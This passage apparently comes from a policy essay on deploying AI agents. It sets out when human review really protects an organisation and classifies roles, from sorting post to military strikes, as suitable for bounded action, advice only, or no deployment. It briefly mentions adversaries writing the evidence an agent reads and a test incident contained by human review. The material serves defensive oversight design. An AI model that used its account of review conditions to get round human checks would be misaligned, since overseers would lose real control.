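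If the organisation couldn't accept that outcome, the agent should only advise. This protects the organisation only if the person who decides has evidence that was neither selected nor summarised by the agent, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to say no. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup: new AI agent risks and how to address them* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage from an incident during one of its tests. If any of these conditions is missing, the reviewer's approval adds little, and the organisation should not use a language model in that role.

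If the main protection against those in charge misusing a power is that many people would have to cooperate, an AI agent should not replace those people, however well it resists outsiders.

| Role | Deciding feature | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine post | Staff can correct mistakes cheaply | Bounded action |
| Small payments under fixed rules | Code limits the total loss | Bounded action |
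| Cutting a suspicious computer off from a network for an hour | Staff can reconnect it | Bounded action, except for computers that others depend on |
| Stopping someone's benefits | The person may go hungry before an appeal succeeds | Advice only |
| Giving out a protected address | Nobody can undo it | Advice only, with confirmation through a second channel |
| Large bank transfers to new accounts | The money may be gone within hours | Advice only, with confirmation through a second channel |
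| Analysing intelligence for targeting | A mistake can kill, and the enemy writes some of the evidence | Advice only if analysts can check the original evidence in time; otherwise none |
| Ordering or carrying out a strike | Nobody can undo it, and the attacker may be a state | No deployment |
| Choosing whom to detain | Those in charge may abuse it | No deployment |

This is more permissive in places than the official advice. Read strictly, the joint guidance would rule out the benefits assistant because case files contain sensitive data. Freestone would exclude targeting analysis because he wants to keep language models out of military operations, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways would allow it with safeguards. That disagreement depends largely on whether analysts in a war will have time to check the system's output. If they won't, Freestone's rule is safer.

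A sensitive role can still be automated without a language model. Some decisions, such as whether to intercept a missile, leave no time for a person to review advice. Software that works from radar measurements can make such a decision without reading anything an enemy has written, although an enemy may still be able to deceive the radar.

Organisations can also redesign a role so that an agent can safely do more of it. A bank might let an agent release transfers to accounts a customer has paid before, up to a daily limit, and hold all other transfers for 24 hours while the customer confirms them by phone. The delay gives the bank time to cancel a fraudulent transfer before the money leaves.
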